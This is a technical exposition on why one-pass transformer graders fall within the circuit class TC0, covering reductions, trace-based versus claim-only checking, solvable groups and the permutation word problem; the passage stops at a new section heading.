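# Checking tasks believed to lie beyond constant-depth threshold circuits

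## One-pass graders and the circuit classes that bound them

A language model can grade a piece of work by reading it and returning a verdict. This takes the least compute when the model writes nothing before the verdict. For example, someone gives the model a 200-line program and the author's claim about what the program prints, then asks whether the claim is right. The model answers with one token, "yes" or "no". A token is the unit of text the model reads and writes, either a word or a piece of one. Most language models are transformers, neural networks that turn each input token into a list of numbers and then revise all the lists together, layer by layer. A single run through the layers is called a forward pass. A *one-pass grader* is a transformer that reads a submission and gives its verdict in one forward pass, with no written intermediate steps.

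A model applies the same number of layers to every submission. A 96-layer model uses 96 layers on a 20-line program and on a 2,000-line one, whether the program halts after ten steps or ten million. A longer input makes the computation wider, because the model has more lists to revise in parallel, but not deeper. Some checks may therefore not fit in one pass, however well the model is trained. Complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time, memory or hardware they need, has a precise model of wide, shallow computation, and most provable results about one-pass graders come from it.

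### Circuits and the chain of classes

A Boolean circuit is a network of gates without loops. Each gate computes a simple function of the bits it receives, and the last gate outputs the answer. A circuit's *size* is how many gates it has, and its *depth* is how many gates a signal passes through on the longest route from any input to the output. Gates that don't depend on each other's outputs can run at the same time, so depth corresponds to running time on unlimited parallel hardware, and size to the amount of hardware. Each circuit handles inputs of only one length, so a method for all lengths requires a *circuit family*, with one circuit for each length n. The family has *polynomial size* if its gate count grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

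A *threshold gate* takes any number of bits and tests whether at least k of them are 1, or at most k. The test "at most 3" on the bits 110011 gives 0, because four of them are 1. AND, OR and NOT are special cases (OR is "at least 1"), so a circuit with threshold gates can do whatever a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates can, and can also count how many bits are 1.

The definition so far lets the circuits for different input lengths be unrelated, so a circuit family can solve problems that no algorithm can. Suppose the input is a string of n ones and the question is whether the nth program in some fixed list ever halts. No algorithm answers this for every n, but a circuit family can, because each answer is a single bit that can be wired into the circuit for that length. Theorists exclude such cases by requiring the family to be *uniform*, meaning that one simple algorithm must produce the circuit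 for every length. In the common version, a machine with only O(log n) bits of memory prints the circuit when given n.

With these terms the classes that matter here line up in a chain.

| Class | Resources | A problem in it | Proved smaller than the next class? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC0 | constant depth, polynomial size; AND, OR and NOT gates with any number of inputs | Does the text contain an "a" directly followed by a "b"? | yes |
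| TC0 | the same, plus threshold gates | Are more than half of the bits 1? | no |
| NC1 | logarithmic depth, polynomial size; gates with two inputs | Is (0 ∧ ¬1) ∨ (¬0 ∧ 1) true? | no |
| L | logarithmic memory | Does a path join two points of a network of two-way links? | no |
| NL | logarithmic memory, with guessing | The same, with one-way links | no |
| P | polynomial time | What does a given circuit output on a given input? | – |

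*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) defines L in the usual way, as the class of problems that can be solved by a Turing machine, the textbook model of a computer, that halts on every input of length n and scans at most c log n cells of its work tape, for some constant c. This is enough space for a few counters and pointers, since a pointer into an input of a million symbols takes 20 bits. NL also lets the machine guess which link to follow next, and the answer is yes if some sequence of guesses reaches the goal.

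Each class contains the one before it. TC0 lies inside NC1 because a logarithmic-depth network of two-input gates can do the counting of one threshold gate, and stacking a constant number of these networks keeps the depth logarithmic. A machine with logarithmic memory can evaluate a uniform NC1 circuit by walking through it and storing only its current route. The last inclusion holds because a machine with O(log n) bits of memory has only polynomially many possible states, so a polynomial-time search can go through all of them.

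Only the lowest inclusion is known to be strict. Furst and colleagues showed in 1984 that AC0 circuits cannot compute a majority vote. The rest are open, and nobody has even ruled out that TC0 equals P. The large results of 2026 concern other questions. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue on the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow's website of results from an internal OpenAI model, lists a proof that L = RL = BPL, meaning that coin flips add nothing to what a logarithmic-memory machine can decide. As of 7 October, none of its titles announced a separation inside the chain. Anthropic's proof of VP ≠ VNP, the subject of Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), came in November, but it concerns algebraic circuits, whose gates add and multiply numbers, and it does not change the last column of the table.

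### Why a forward pass fits into TC0

The result that places one-pass graders in this chain comes from Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*. They study the *log-precision transformer*: a transformer with a fixed number of layers whose internal numbers have O(log n) bits on inputs of n tokens. That much precision lets the model name any position in its input. It does not let the model squeeze a long input into a single vector without loss, so the work has to spread across positions. The theorem is that uniform TC0 circuits can simulate any such transformer. If the transformer has d layers, the circuit has depth

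$$3 + (9 + 2d_{\oplus})\,d,$$

where $d_{\oplus}$ is the depth of a circuit that adds up n short numbers. For 96 layers this comes to 867 plus 192 times $d_{\oplus}$. It is a large number, but n does not appear in it.

The proof uses two facts, one about short inputs and one about sums. Any function of $c \log n$ bits has only $2^{c \log n} = n^c$ possible inputs, so a circuit can store its whole table of values, with one AND gate for each possible input and one OR gate for each output bit. Counting the NOT gates, the circuit has depth 3, and for fixed c its size is polynomial in n, as TC0 requires. For example, if n = 1,024 and c = 2, the function reads 20 bits and its table has n², or about a million, rows.

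Almost every operation inside a transformer acts on a few short numbers and therefore reduces to a lookup of this kind. The exception is attention, the step in which each position gathers information from the others. An attention head at position i computes a weighted average over all n positions:

$$a_i = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{s(h_i,h_j)}{Z_i}\, h_j, \qquad Z_i = \sum_{j=1}^{n} s(h_i,h_j).$$

Here $h_j$ is the vector at position j, and $s$ measures how relevant position j is to position i. The two sums run over the whole input, so no table of polynomial size can hold them, but threshold gates can compute them. A whole number with O(log n) bits is no larger than some power of n, so a lookup can rewrite it as a row of bits containing that many ones. With the rows for all n numbers side by side, the sum is the total number of ones, which one layer of threshold gates ("at least 1?", "at least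 2?" and so on) can count. Floating-point numbers are harder to add because a sum of very large and very small terms may need many more digits than the terms have. Merrill and Sabharwal define addition the way hardware performs it, dropping the terms too small to matter, and show that this approximate sum is also in TC0.

Each layer has depth $9 + 2d_{\oplus}$. The circuit looks up all the relevance scores in parallel (depth 3), adds them to get $Z_i$ (depth $d_{\oplus}$), looks up each weighted term (depth 3), adds those terms (depth $d_{\oplus}$), and looks up the result of the layer's remaining arithmetic, including the feedforward network (depth 3). The total depth is the sum over all layers, plus 3 for the initial conversion of tokens into vectors.

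The argument does not depend on the weights and holds for any relevance function and any feedforward network that the precision allows, so neither more training data nor more parameters per layer gets a model out of TC0. Better instructions, such as a grading rubric, do not either, because they are just more input. Merrill and Sabharwal construct transformers that take the description of a constant-depth threshold circuit in the prompt and evaluate that circuit on the rest of the input. A good prompt can therefore specify which TC0 computation a model carries out, but it cannot add the depth needed to go beyond TC0.

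### How close the bound is

Later work has tightened this upper bound in several ways. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers*, translate any log-precision transformer into a single sentence of first-order logic extended with a majority quantifier. Besides "for some position" and "for every position", such a sentence can use "for at least half of the positions". The logic can express that a text contains as many a's as b's with all the a's first, or that its brackets balance. It defines exactly the problems in TC0 under DLOGTIME uniformity, a stricter condition that requires an algorithm to answer any query about the circuit's wiring in O(log n) time.

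Transformers are defined over real numbers, which can carry unlimited information, so a bound that assumes limited precision might not cover them. Chiang (2024), in *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0*, closes most of this gap by proving the same bound, DLOGTIME-uniform TC0, for numbers with polynomially many bits. A lookup table for n-bit numbers has $2^n$ rows, too many at this precision, so Chiang carries out the arithmetic directly. Adding or multiplying n long numbers is in TC0, as is division, and a truncated Taylor series gives exponentials and square roots to the accuracy needed. For hard-attention models, in which a head attends only to the highest-scoring positions and splits its weight evenly among ties, Chiang needs no rounding, provided that the weights are rational and the model omits layer normalization, a rescaling step.

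Deployed models depart from the log-precision model in the other direction, because their number format stays the same however long the input is. Merrill and Sabharwal's logic paper shows that with p bits per number, a head can give non-zero weight to at most $2^{2^p}$ positions. On longer inputs, evenly spread attention rounds to zero at every position. This hardly matters at 16 bits, because evenly spread attention survives up to about 10^8 tokens in float16 and about 10^42 in bfloat16. In an 8-bit format it fails at around 2,048 tokens, which is shorter than many programs. The log-precision model therefore slightly overstates what real graders can compute on long enough inputs, which makes the negative results safer.

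Nobody has shown that a plain transformer can solve every problem in TC0, and Merrill and Sabharwal doubt that it can. In each layer, attention makes about n² comparisons between pairs of positions, while a TC0 circuit may have n³ gates or n^10. *Padding*, which means adding blank tokens to the input, makes up the difference by widening the computation without deepening it. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) proves that hard-attention transformers with polynomially many blanks recognise exactly the problems in TC0. In the logic used for the construction, a sentence with three variables has n³ ways to assign positions to those variables. The construction appends one blank for each assignment, and each layer evaluates one more level of the sentence at all the blanks simultaneously. A submission of 1,000 tokens would need a billion blanks, so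 the construction shows what is possible in principle but is not a practical method.

In *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026) extend the equivalence to softmax attention, which practical models use, provided that a simple algorithm can set the model's parameters separately for each input length. They find that neither vector width nor precision beyond O(log n) bits changes the result, but that models with constant precision reach only AC0, even with padding. This agrees with the proof above, which used threshold gates only for the two long sums.

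No one-pass grader, padded or not, can do a grading task correctly at every input length if the task lies outside TC0. If the task is in TC0, some padded transformer can do it, but an unpadded transformer or a model that a company has trained might not be able to.

### Reductions, and what "cannot" means

To argue that a task lies outside TC0, one compares it with a problem already believed to lie outside, using a *reduction*. A reduction from problem A to problem B translates every instance of A into an instance of B with the same answer. Anyone who can solve B can then solve A, so B is at least as hard.

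The translation must itself be computable with few resources, here in AC0 or TC0. Otherwise, a polynomial-time translation could evaluate the formula itself and output "1 = 1" if it was true and "1 = 0" if it was false, and comparing two digits would wrongly count as being as hard as evaluating formulas.

A problem is *complete* for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every problem in it, under such reductions. Buss proved in 1987 that evaluating Boolean formulas made of constants, like the one in the table, is complete for NC1. Chiang contrasts this with checking whether a formula is well formed. The two tasks look similar, but the second is a matter of matching brackets, and transformers can do it.

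Evaluating Boolean formulas is complete for NC1, so if a one-pass grader could evaluate every formula correctly, TC0 would equal NC1. By the simulation theorem, such a grader would give a TC0 circuit family that evaluates formulas. For any other problem in NC1, a constant-depth circuit can translate the inputs into formulas and feed them to that family. The combined circuit still has constant depth, so every problem in NC1 would be in TC0. The claim that a one-pass grader cannot evaluate Boolean formulas therefore depends on TC0 and NC1 being different, which is strongly believed but unproved.

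The assumption behind a hardness result depends on the problem. Deciding whether an arbitrary context-free grammar (a set of rewriting rules for building strings) generates a given string is complete for P, so TC0 circuits can't do it unless TC0 = P. Assuming that TC0 differs from P is safer than assuming that it differs from NC1, because the second assumption implies the first, while TC0 could differ from P and still equal NC1. When a grading task allows more than one reduction, the one from the larger class gives the firmer conclusion.

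A few impossibility results don't depend on unproven assumptions. One concerns the permanent of a matrix, which is a sum of products. Each product multiplies one entry from each row, with no two from the same column, and the sum covers all such choices. Allender showed in 1999 that DLOGTIME-uniform TC0 does not contain the permanent. Log-precision transformers fall inside that class, so they cannot compute permanents, though few graders will ever need to.

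Integer division is complete for TC0. Merrill and Sabharwal point out in their logic paper that the verdict of any log-precision transformer on any input therefore equals one particular bit of the quotient of two integers, which a simple formula derives from the input. In this sense, a grader's forward pass over a 200-line program is no harder than one very long division.

### What the theorem leaves open

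If TC0 and NC1 differ, every one-pass grader gets at least one formula wrong at infinitely many input lengths. The theorem does not give the first such length or the error rate. Merrill and Sabharwal state that their negative results apply once n is large enough, and that a practical transformer may easily solve such problems when n is small. There are finitely many programs of at most 200 lines of ordinary length, so a table of answers for them exists. The theory alone therefore does not rule out the grader from the opening example. Under the same assumption, it does rule out a fixed model that stays correct as the programs grow.

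In *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?*, Strobl, Merrill and colleagues address the objection that any real model has a maximum input length. They answer that this maximum keeps rising, and that fixing it would make every problem finite and erase the distinctions between classes. They also note that some theoretical limits seem to matter even on short inputs, citing 2020 experiments by Bhattamishra and colleagues in which transformers failed to learn parity (whether the number of ones in a string is odd) on strings of 2 to 50 symbols. But parity is in TC0, since threshold gates can count, and Chiang and Cholak have built a transformer by hand that recognises it. The failure therefore comes from training and is not evidence about where TC0 ends, though it does show that a trained model can fall well short of the bound on quite short inputs.

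The theorem also concerns correctness on every input. A grader that accepts 99 per cent of the right claims and rejects 99 per cent of the wrong ones does not contradict it, because the hard instances may be rare among the submissions it receives. But someone trying to fool the grader can look for those instances, so worst-case results matter in that setting. The negative results extend to approximate solutions only where approximation has separately been proved hard.

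The proof requires the model to have a fixed number of layers and to generate no tokens before its verdict. If a network repeats a block of layers more often on longer inputs, its depth grows with n, and the depth formula no longer gives a constant. The form of the verdict doesn't matter, so the theorem covers a mark from 1 to 10 as well as a "yes" or "no". It also covers models whose positions can attend only to earlier ones, as in most chat models. But when a model's output is fed back in as input, each new token adds another full pass through the layers, and Merrill and Sabharwal state in their logic paper that their proof then fails. This applies to hidden reasoning too, so a model that produces a thousand hidden tokens before displaying "yes" is not a one-pass grader.

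## Stating the grading job, and ruling out the checks that only look sequential

A complexity class contains problems, and a problem has a right answer for every input of every length. "Grade this log" is too vague to belong to any class. Whether one pass is enough can depend on details that people leave out when they describe a grading job, so the first step is to write down:

1. what the grader reads: the input, the claimed result, and any steps in between;
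2. which parts of that text can grow without limit;
3. what stays the same from one submission to the next;
4. whether the grader must judge every possible submission correctly, or only most of those it receives.

A log lists n rearrangements of five boxes on a shelf, followed by a claim about the boxes' final order. The grader reads the log and the claim, but not the orders in between. The log can be any length, the number of boxes is always five, and the grader must be right on every log. A rearrangement of a fixed set of items is a *permutation*, and five items have 120 of them. The grader must therefore decide whether n given permutations of five items, carried out in order, have the same effect as another given permutation a. This problem is complete for NC1, so no one-pass grader solves it at every length unless TC0 = NC1.

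A small change to the second item can alter the verdict. Suppose that at most three entries in the log move any boxes. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) shows that this version is in TC0. The circuit marks the entries that move something, counts the marks to find the first, second and third, and looks up their combined effect in a table. Any fixed number works in place of three, however long the log is.

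The example is also relevant to the fourth item. If nearly all the logs a grader receives have at most three real moves, this circuit is nearly always right, although it fails on other logs.

The notation of the submission can also affect how hard it is to check. Immerman and Landau remark in *The Complexity of Iterated Multiplication* that multiplying n integers would drop to AC0 if the integers were written as tally marks. Tally marks make the input far longer, and the circuit's size is allowed to be polynomial in that longer length. Choosing decimal over binary makes no such difference, but this took a long time to establish. Allender recalls in *The Division Breakthroughs* that nobody used to know how to convert base ten to base two in logarithmic memory. The conversion is now known to be in TC0, because it needs only powers of ten, products and sums.

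### Fixed rules and rules that come with the submission

The third item on the list, what stays the same, often determines the complexity class. Immerman and Landau study the task of multiplying n objects in a given order, and vary the kind of object. The table follows their results, except that the first row includes a later result on integers and the second row comes from the theory of solvable groups.

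| The submission asks for the product of n … | Class |
|---|---|
| integers | in TC0 |
| permutations of four items | in TC0 |
| permutations of five items | complete for NC1 |
| 3 × 3 matrices of bits, with arithmetic modulo 2 | complete for NC1 |
| permutations of n items | complete for L |
| n × n matrices of bits, with OR in place of addition | complete for NL |

With five boxes, the shelf has 120 possible orders however long the log is. With n boxes, the number of orders grows too, and the problem moves up to L. It stays within L because a machine can find where box 7 ends up by following that box through the log, and a pointer to its current place takes only O(log n) bits. The completeness results hold under very weak reductions, in which each bit of the translated instance depends on at most one bit of the original, so the translation itself does almost no computation.

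The same shift occurs when a grader checks texts against a finite-state machine, a device that reads one symbol at a time and moves between a fixed number of states. If the machine is always the same, the check is in NC1 at worst. If each submission includes its own machine, the machine can have n states and its symbols can permute them in any way, so the check is at least as hard as composing permutations of n items. The difficulty rises more steeply for grammars. Checking a fixed bracket notation is in TC0, whereas the P-complete problem in the previous section takes both a grammar and a string as input, as Merrill and Sabharwal note.

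A rubric in the prompt counts as fixed if it is the same for every submission, even though the model reads it along with the submission. Rules that the submitter can choose count as input. But a fixed rule set can be so large that treating it as fixed is not very useful. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) constructs constant-depth transformers for a wide range of finite-state machines, and the depth of its general construction grows like |Q|² log |Q|, where |Q| is the number of states. For 24 states this expression is about 2,600. It is only an upper bound, and particular machines need far fewer layers, but a machine with thousands of states is better treated as one whose size grows.

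### A bare claim is as hard to check as to compute

In a *claim-only check*, the grader sees the input and the claimed result but none of the steps between. When the answer is short, this kind of check is no easier than finding the answer, even though checking often seems easier.

Suppose that some TC0 circuit C checks claims about the five boxes, so that C(x, a) = 1 exactly when the log x has the combined effect a. One can build a circuit that computes the effect from 120 copies of C. Each copy reads the same log, but has a different permutation wired in as the claim. All the copies run at the same time, and exactly one of them outputs 1. If the permutations have numbers from 0 to 119, the answer takes seven bits, and one OR gate produces each bit:

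$$y_j = \bigvee_{a \,:\, a_j = 1} C(x, a).$$

The gate for bit j reads the copies whose wired-in number has a 1 in bit j. The new circuit is about 120 times as large as C and one gate deeper, so it is still a TC0 circuit. A TC0 checker therefore gives a TC0 solver. Conversely, a TC0 solver gives a TC0 checker, which computes the answer and compares it with the claim.

The same argument applies beyond boxes, to any task whose answer has at most n^c possible values for some constant c. The solver needs at most n^c copies of the checker, so it still has polynomial size. This covers yes-or-no answers, a choice from a list, the position of an item, and any whole number that stays below a fixed power of n. If several answers are right, the circuit takes the first one that the checker accepts. In their work on models that score reasoning, He and colleagues similarly conclude that a constant-depth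 verifier given only the conclusion would also be a constant-depth solver.

The argument requires the checker to judge all 120 claims correctly, including implausible ones. If the mistakes follow a pattern, the job may be easier. For example, every permutation is either even or odd, depending on whether it takes an even or an odd number of swaps, and a log is odd exactly when it has an odd number of odd entries. A threshold circuit can count the odd entries. Comparing the log's parity with the claim's catches 60 of the 119 wrong claims, and it catches every mistake if the only mistake anyone makes is to forget one swap. The description of the job should therefore specify which wrong claims can occur, and it should include all of them if someone may try to fool the grader.

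The trick with parallel copies fails when the answer is long, because an answer with n bits has 2^n possible values, too many for a circuit of polynomial size. Solving linear equations, Ax = b, is an example. Merrill and Sabharwal list it among the tasks that one pass cannot do if TC0 differs from P. (The P-complete form asks for a solution with no negative entries.) A TC0 circuit can still check a proposed solution without further evidence, because the check takes only products and sums, which are in TC0. The circuit multiplies out Ax, compares the result with b, and confirms that no entry of x is negative.

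That evidence is missing when the claim is only that a solution exists, or that none does. The answer is then just yes or no, so checking it is as hard as deciding the question. A long answer can also lose its advantage if the grader must be able to check any single digit without seeing the others. Immerman and Landau turn their multiplication tasks into yes-or-no problems this way, by asking whether bit i of the product is 1. A circuit that could check every such claim could compute all the bits in parallel.

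### A written trace makes the check easy, if it has no gaps

In a *trace-supplied check*, the submission includes every intermediate state. For the boxes, it gives the starting order, the order after each entry of the log, and the final order. The grader then answers many small questions instead of one long one. For each entry t, it checks whether applying that entry to the order on line t − 1 gives the order on line t.

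Each question involves three things with 120 possible values apiece, so a table with 120³, or about 1.7 million, rows is enough to answer it. The table stays the same size however long the log is. The circuit uses one copy of the table for each step, runs all the copies in parallel, and combines the results with a single AND gate. Two more comparisons test whether the first line shows the starting order and the last line shows the claimed one. If every check succeeds, the claim is right, because the first line is correct and each correct line makes the next one correct, up to the last. Although this argument goes line by line, the circuit checks all the lines at once. If the lines are at known positions in the input, the whole check is even in AC0.

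This method extends well beyond NC1. A Turing machine can carry out any polynomial-time computation, and each cell of its tape depends only on that cell, its two neighbours and the machine's state one step earlier. If the trace records the full tape at every step, a constant-depth circuit can check it, even for a problem that is complete for P. But a program that runs for ten million steps needs a trace of at least ten million lines, and the model has to read all of them.

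A trace-supplied check also tests something slightly different from a claim-only check. Two slips in a trace can cancel and leave a correct final order, in which case the trace-supplied check rejects the submission and the claim-only check accepts it. Someone who cares only about the result may count that rejection as an error, but someone grading the working will not.

He and colleagues apply the idea to process reward models, which score the individual steps of a model's written reasoning. A process reward model that works in one pass can check a chain of steps only when each step follows, by a constant-depth computation, from the input and a bounded number of earlier steps. A running product meets this condition. Ordinary written reasoning may not, because both people and language models skip steps.

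A single gap in a trace can bring back the full difficulty of checking the log. If a trace gives the order of the boxes up to line 400 and resumes at line 600, then to check line 600 the grader must decide whether 200 permutations together turn one known order into another, which is a claim-only check on 200 entries. More generally, any log of m permutations can be surrounded with entries that move nothing until it has n = m² entries. The trace can then include every line for the added entries, where the order never changes, and omit the m − 1 intermediate orders inside the original log. A grader that could check this submission for each of the 120 possible claims would solve the original problem, and its size would still be polynomial in m. In this sense, a gap of about √n lines, or 100 lines in a log of 10,000, is as hard as having no trace. The same proof works for gaps whose length is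 any fixed positive power of n.

Short gaps between recorded orders do no such harm. If the trace shows only every second order, the table needs 120 times as many rows. With k entries between two recorded orders, the table must cover 120^k combinations of entries. For k = log₂ n this is about n^6.9, which is still polynomial, although the table would be too large to build in practice when n is large.

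Trained models tolerate gaps less well than these circuits do. He and colleagues trained small transformers to compose long sequences of permutations while writing down every k-th intermediate product. Models that wrote every product reached an accuracy of 1.000, and those that skipped any stayed at chance. The experiment tested writing traces rather than grading them, but it suggests that a grader should get every state, even where the theory allows gaps.

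### Jobs that fit into constant depth

Many tasks that people do one step at a time don't require a long chain of steps. Before trying to prove that a check is hard, one should see whether it is one of these tasks.

**The last written value.** The task is to find the value a variable holds at line t of a program that sets it many times. Only the latest write before t matters, so a circuit does not need to process the lines in order. For each earlier line i, it tests whether line i writes to the variable and no line between i and t does. Exactly one line passes, and its value is the answer. The circuit tests all pairs of lines in parallel, so the task is in AC0. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (2023) calls this kind of memory cell a flip-flop and treats looking it up as a natural job for a single attention head. The same lookup works for a trace that records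 only the variable that changed at each step.

The carry in binary addition behaves like a flip-flop. Two ones in a column set the carry to 1, two zeros set it to 0, and a one with a zero leaves it as it was. The carry into any column therefore depends on the nearest column to the right in which the two digits agree. This is why adding two numbers is in AC0, even though the method taught in school works from right to left.

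In a running total, the balance after transaction t is the sum of the first t amounts. Threshold circuits can add n numbers in constant depth, and they can compute all n balances at once, each with its own copy of the adding circuit. A grader therefore doesn't need the previous balance to check the current one.

The task looks harder if the balance cannot fall below zero, because a withdrawal that meets the floor loses part of its effect. The order of transactions now matters: a withdrawal of 8 followed by a deposit of 5 leaves 5 in an empty account, while the reverse order leaves nothing. But ordinary sums still give the answer. If S_t is the total without the floor and the account starts empty, the balance is

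$$b_t = S_t - \min(0, S_1, \dots, S_t).$$

For the amounts +5, −8 and +4, the running totals are 5, −3 and 1. The smallest is −3, so the final balance is 1 + 3 = 4, which matches the last of the step-by-step balances, 5, 0 and 4. Liu and colleagues study the version with a limit at both ends, which they picture as a walker on a line of cells between two walls. Their construction finds the walker's most recent contact with a wall and adds up the moves since then. If a layer can take the maximum of several values, two layers are enough for any number of moves and cells, though the width still grows. In models trained on the task, they found attention heads that pick out the latest contact with each wall.

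**Sorting.** An item's place in the sorted list is one more than the number of items that come before it in the ordering, with ties broken by original position. A circuit compares all pairs, counts the results for each item with threshold gates, and sends the item to its place. Sorting by hand takes many rounds because a person makes few comparisons at a time.

**Bracket matching.** The height at each position is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones. With one type of bracket, the text is well formed if the height never falls below zero and ends at zero. With several types, the circuit must also find each opening bracket's partner, which is at the first later position where the height returns to its value from before the opening. The circuit can test all pairs of positions at once to find the partners and check that their types match. A person would use a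 stack, adding and removing brackets in turn, but the circuit needs only the heights.

**Long multiplication and division.** Multiplying two n-digit numbers by hand produces n rows, each a shifted multiple of the first number. The rows do not depend on each other, so the only remaining step is to add n numbers.

Division is much less obvious, since each digit of the quotient seems to need the remainder that the last one left. Allender explains how a method by Beame, Cook and Hoover avoids this. To divide by y, choose j so that y lies between 2^(j−1) and 2^j, and set u = 1 − y/2^j. Then u is at most ½, and

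$$\frac{1}{y} = 2^{-j}\,(1 + u + u^2 + u^3 + \dots).$$

For y = 3, j is 2 and u is ¼, so the series gives ¼ × (1 + ¼ + 1/16 + …) = ⅓. About n terms give n correct bits. The circuit can add the terms in constant depth, so the remaining work is computing the powers of u, which requires multiplying many long numbers together.

It does so by turning multiplication into addition. A long number is determined by its remainders modulo enough small primes. Modulo a prime, each non-zero remainder is a power of one fixed number, so multiplying remainders means adding exponents. Modulo 7, for example, the successive powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. To multiply 4, 5 and 6, the circuit looks up their exponents (4, 5 and 3), adds them to get 12, and looks up 3^12, which is 1 modulo 7. This matches the actual product, 120, which leaves remainder 1 when divided by 7. Both lookups are short, and threshold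 gates can add the n exponents.

The hard part is turning the remainders back into an ordinary number. The standard formula gives the right number plus rM, where M is the product of all the primes and r is an unknown integer. There are only polynomially many candidates for r, so the circuit can subtract each multiple of M in parallel and keep the result that lies between 0 and M, much as the solver for the boxes tested its 120 candidates. But nobody knew how to write M in binary without a polynomial-time computation, so although the circuits existed, the algorithm that constructed them was too powerful for the usual notion of uniformity. Chiu's 1995 master's thesis, which most of the field did not know about for several years, led to a method that avoids this problem by computing each binary digit through division by powers of two while the number is still in remainder form.

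Hesse completed the work in 2001 with circuits for division in DLOGTIME-uniform TC0, the strictest version of the class in common use. Hesse, Allender and Barrington published the full account in 2002. *Corrigendum to “Uniform constant-depth threshold circuits for division and iterated multiplication”* (Hesse, Allender and Barrington, 2014) withdraws part of one corollary, but the theorem on division stands. Because the circuits are uniform, a single padded transformer can check quotients of every length.

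### Four shuffled items and five

The order of operations does not affect a sum or a product of numbers. It does affect a shuffle, even with three items, but constant-depth circuits can track shuffles of three or four items because they can recover the effect of the order by counting.

With three items, let r be the rotation that moves every item one place along, and f the swap of two particular items. Every one of the six permutations is r^a f^b, where a is 0, 1 or 2 and b is 0 or 1. Moving a swap past a rotation reverses the rotation: f r = r⁻¹ f. Pushing all the swaps in a sequence to the right therefore gives

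$$r^{a_1} f^{b_1} r^{a_2} f^{b_2} \cdots r^{a_n} f^{b_n} = r^{A} f^{B}, \qquad A = \sum_{t=1}^{n} (-1)^{b_1 + \dots + b_{t-1}}\, a_t, \qquad B = \sum_{t=1}^{n} b_t.$$

The circuit first counts the swaps before each position to determine the sign of each rotation. It then adds the signed rotations modulo 3 and the swaps modulo 2, so two rounds of counting replace n steps of shuffling.

Four items need one more round. Every permutation of four items is a permutation of the first three followed or preceded by one of four special moves: do nothing, or swap the items in two pairs at once. Write step t as v_t s_t, with the special move v_t and the three-item permutation s_t. The circuit already knows how to compute the running products p_t = s_1 ⋯ s_t. The whole sequence equals

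$$v_1 \,(p_1 v_2 p_1^{-1})\,(p_2 v_3 p_2^{-1}) \cdots (p_{n-1} v_n p_{n-1}^{-1})\; p_n.$$

Each expression in brackets is again one of the four special moves, and a table lookup finds which one. The special moves can be done in any order, and each undoes itself, so the circuit only has to compute whether each occurs an even or odd number of times.

A *group* is a set of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the permutations of four items. A group is *solvable* if it breaks down into finitely many layers whose operations can be done in any order once the earlier layers are known. The word problem of a group asks whether a given sequence of its elements multiplies out to the identity, the operation that changes nothing. As He and colleagues recall, Barrington and Thérien showed in 1988 that the word problem of every solvable group is in TC0. A group's size does not determine how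 hard its word problem is. The permutations of four items combined with a counter modulo 1,000 form a solvable group with 24,000 elements, so its word problem is in TC0, while the 60 even permutations of five items form a group whose word problem is complete for NC1.

There is a general test for processes with a fixed number of states. A 1965 theorem of Krohn and Rhodes breaks every such process down into flip-flops and simple groups, which are groups that do not split further. Liu and colleagues use it to show that a constant-depth transformer can simulate the process if all its groups are solvable. If any group is non-solvable, no such transformer exists unless TC0 = NC1.

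For a program that only copies values between variables, adding one variable can change which of the two cases applies. The program can swap x and y in three steps if it has a spare variable: copy x to the spare, y to x, and the spare to y. With five variables in total, the first copy that overwrites a distinct value leaves at most four distinct values, so the program can shuffle at most four items and tracking it is in TC0. With six variables, it can shuffle five values, and tracking it is as hard as tracking the boxes.

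As with parity, training can fail to find a constant-depth circuit that exists. In experiments by He and colleagues, four-layer transformers were trained, without intermediate steps, on a solvable group with 60 elements, built from the even permutations of four items and a counter modulo 5. On sequences of 128 elements, the models were right a quarter of the time, as they would be if they computed the part that plain counting gives and guessed the rest. Liu and colleagues had more success with solvable groups on sequences of 100 steps, using up to 16 layers and keeping the best of 20 training runs. But their parity models became less accurate on sequences that were longer or had unfamiliar proportions of ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models count the ones and then use a memorized answer for whether that count is even, which fails for counts that were rare in training.

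Looking at what changes when two steps are swapped helps tell an easy job from a hard one. If nothing ever changes, counting is enough. If something does, the difference made by the order of two operations a and b is what remains after carrying out a, b, the reverse of a and the reverse of b. For permutations of four items, these differences generate the 12 even permutations. The differences among those 12 generate only the four special moves, whose order makes no difference, so three rounds of counting suffice. For five items, the differences generate the 60 even permutations, and the differences among those generate the same 60 again, so adding rounds of counting never reduces how much the order matters.

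## Composing permutations and evaluating Boolean formulas

With five boxes, rounds of counting never remove the effect of the order of the rearrangements. Another constant-depth method might still exist. The main reason to doubt it is a theorem from 1986, which shows that a long enough list of rearrangements of five boxes can carry out any computation in NC1. A constant-depth method for tracking the boxes would therefore give a constant-depth method for everything else in NC1.

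### The word problem of five items

The 120 permutations of five items form the group S5, and the 60 even ones form the group A5. In the usual notation, (1 2 3 4 5) moves the box in place 1 to place 2, the box in place 2 to place 3, and so on, and the box in place 5 to place 1. A permutation that moves all five boxes in a single loop is a *5-cycle*. In a product, the leftmost permutation acts first, as in a log.

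Checking a log's claimed result is the same task as the *word problem* of S5, which is to decide whether a sequence of these permutations multiplies out to the identity. A log has the effect g exactly when appending the inverse g⁻¹ gives a log that changes nothing.

Take a = (1 2 3 4 5) and b = (1 3 5 4 2), and suppose that the log is a, b, a⁻¹, b⁻¹. Following each box gives:

| Starting place | after a | after b | after a⁻¹ | after b⁻¹ |
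|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

The log has the effect (1 3 2 5 4), so the answer is no. A method that ignored the order would return yes, because a and b each occur once forwards and once in reverse. Adding a fifth entry, (1 4 5 2 3), would put the boxes back where they started.

### Multiplying in pairs

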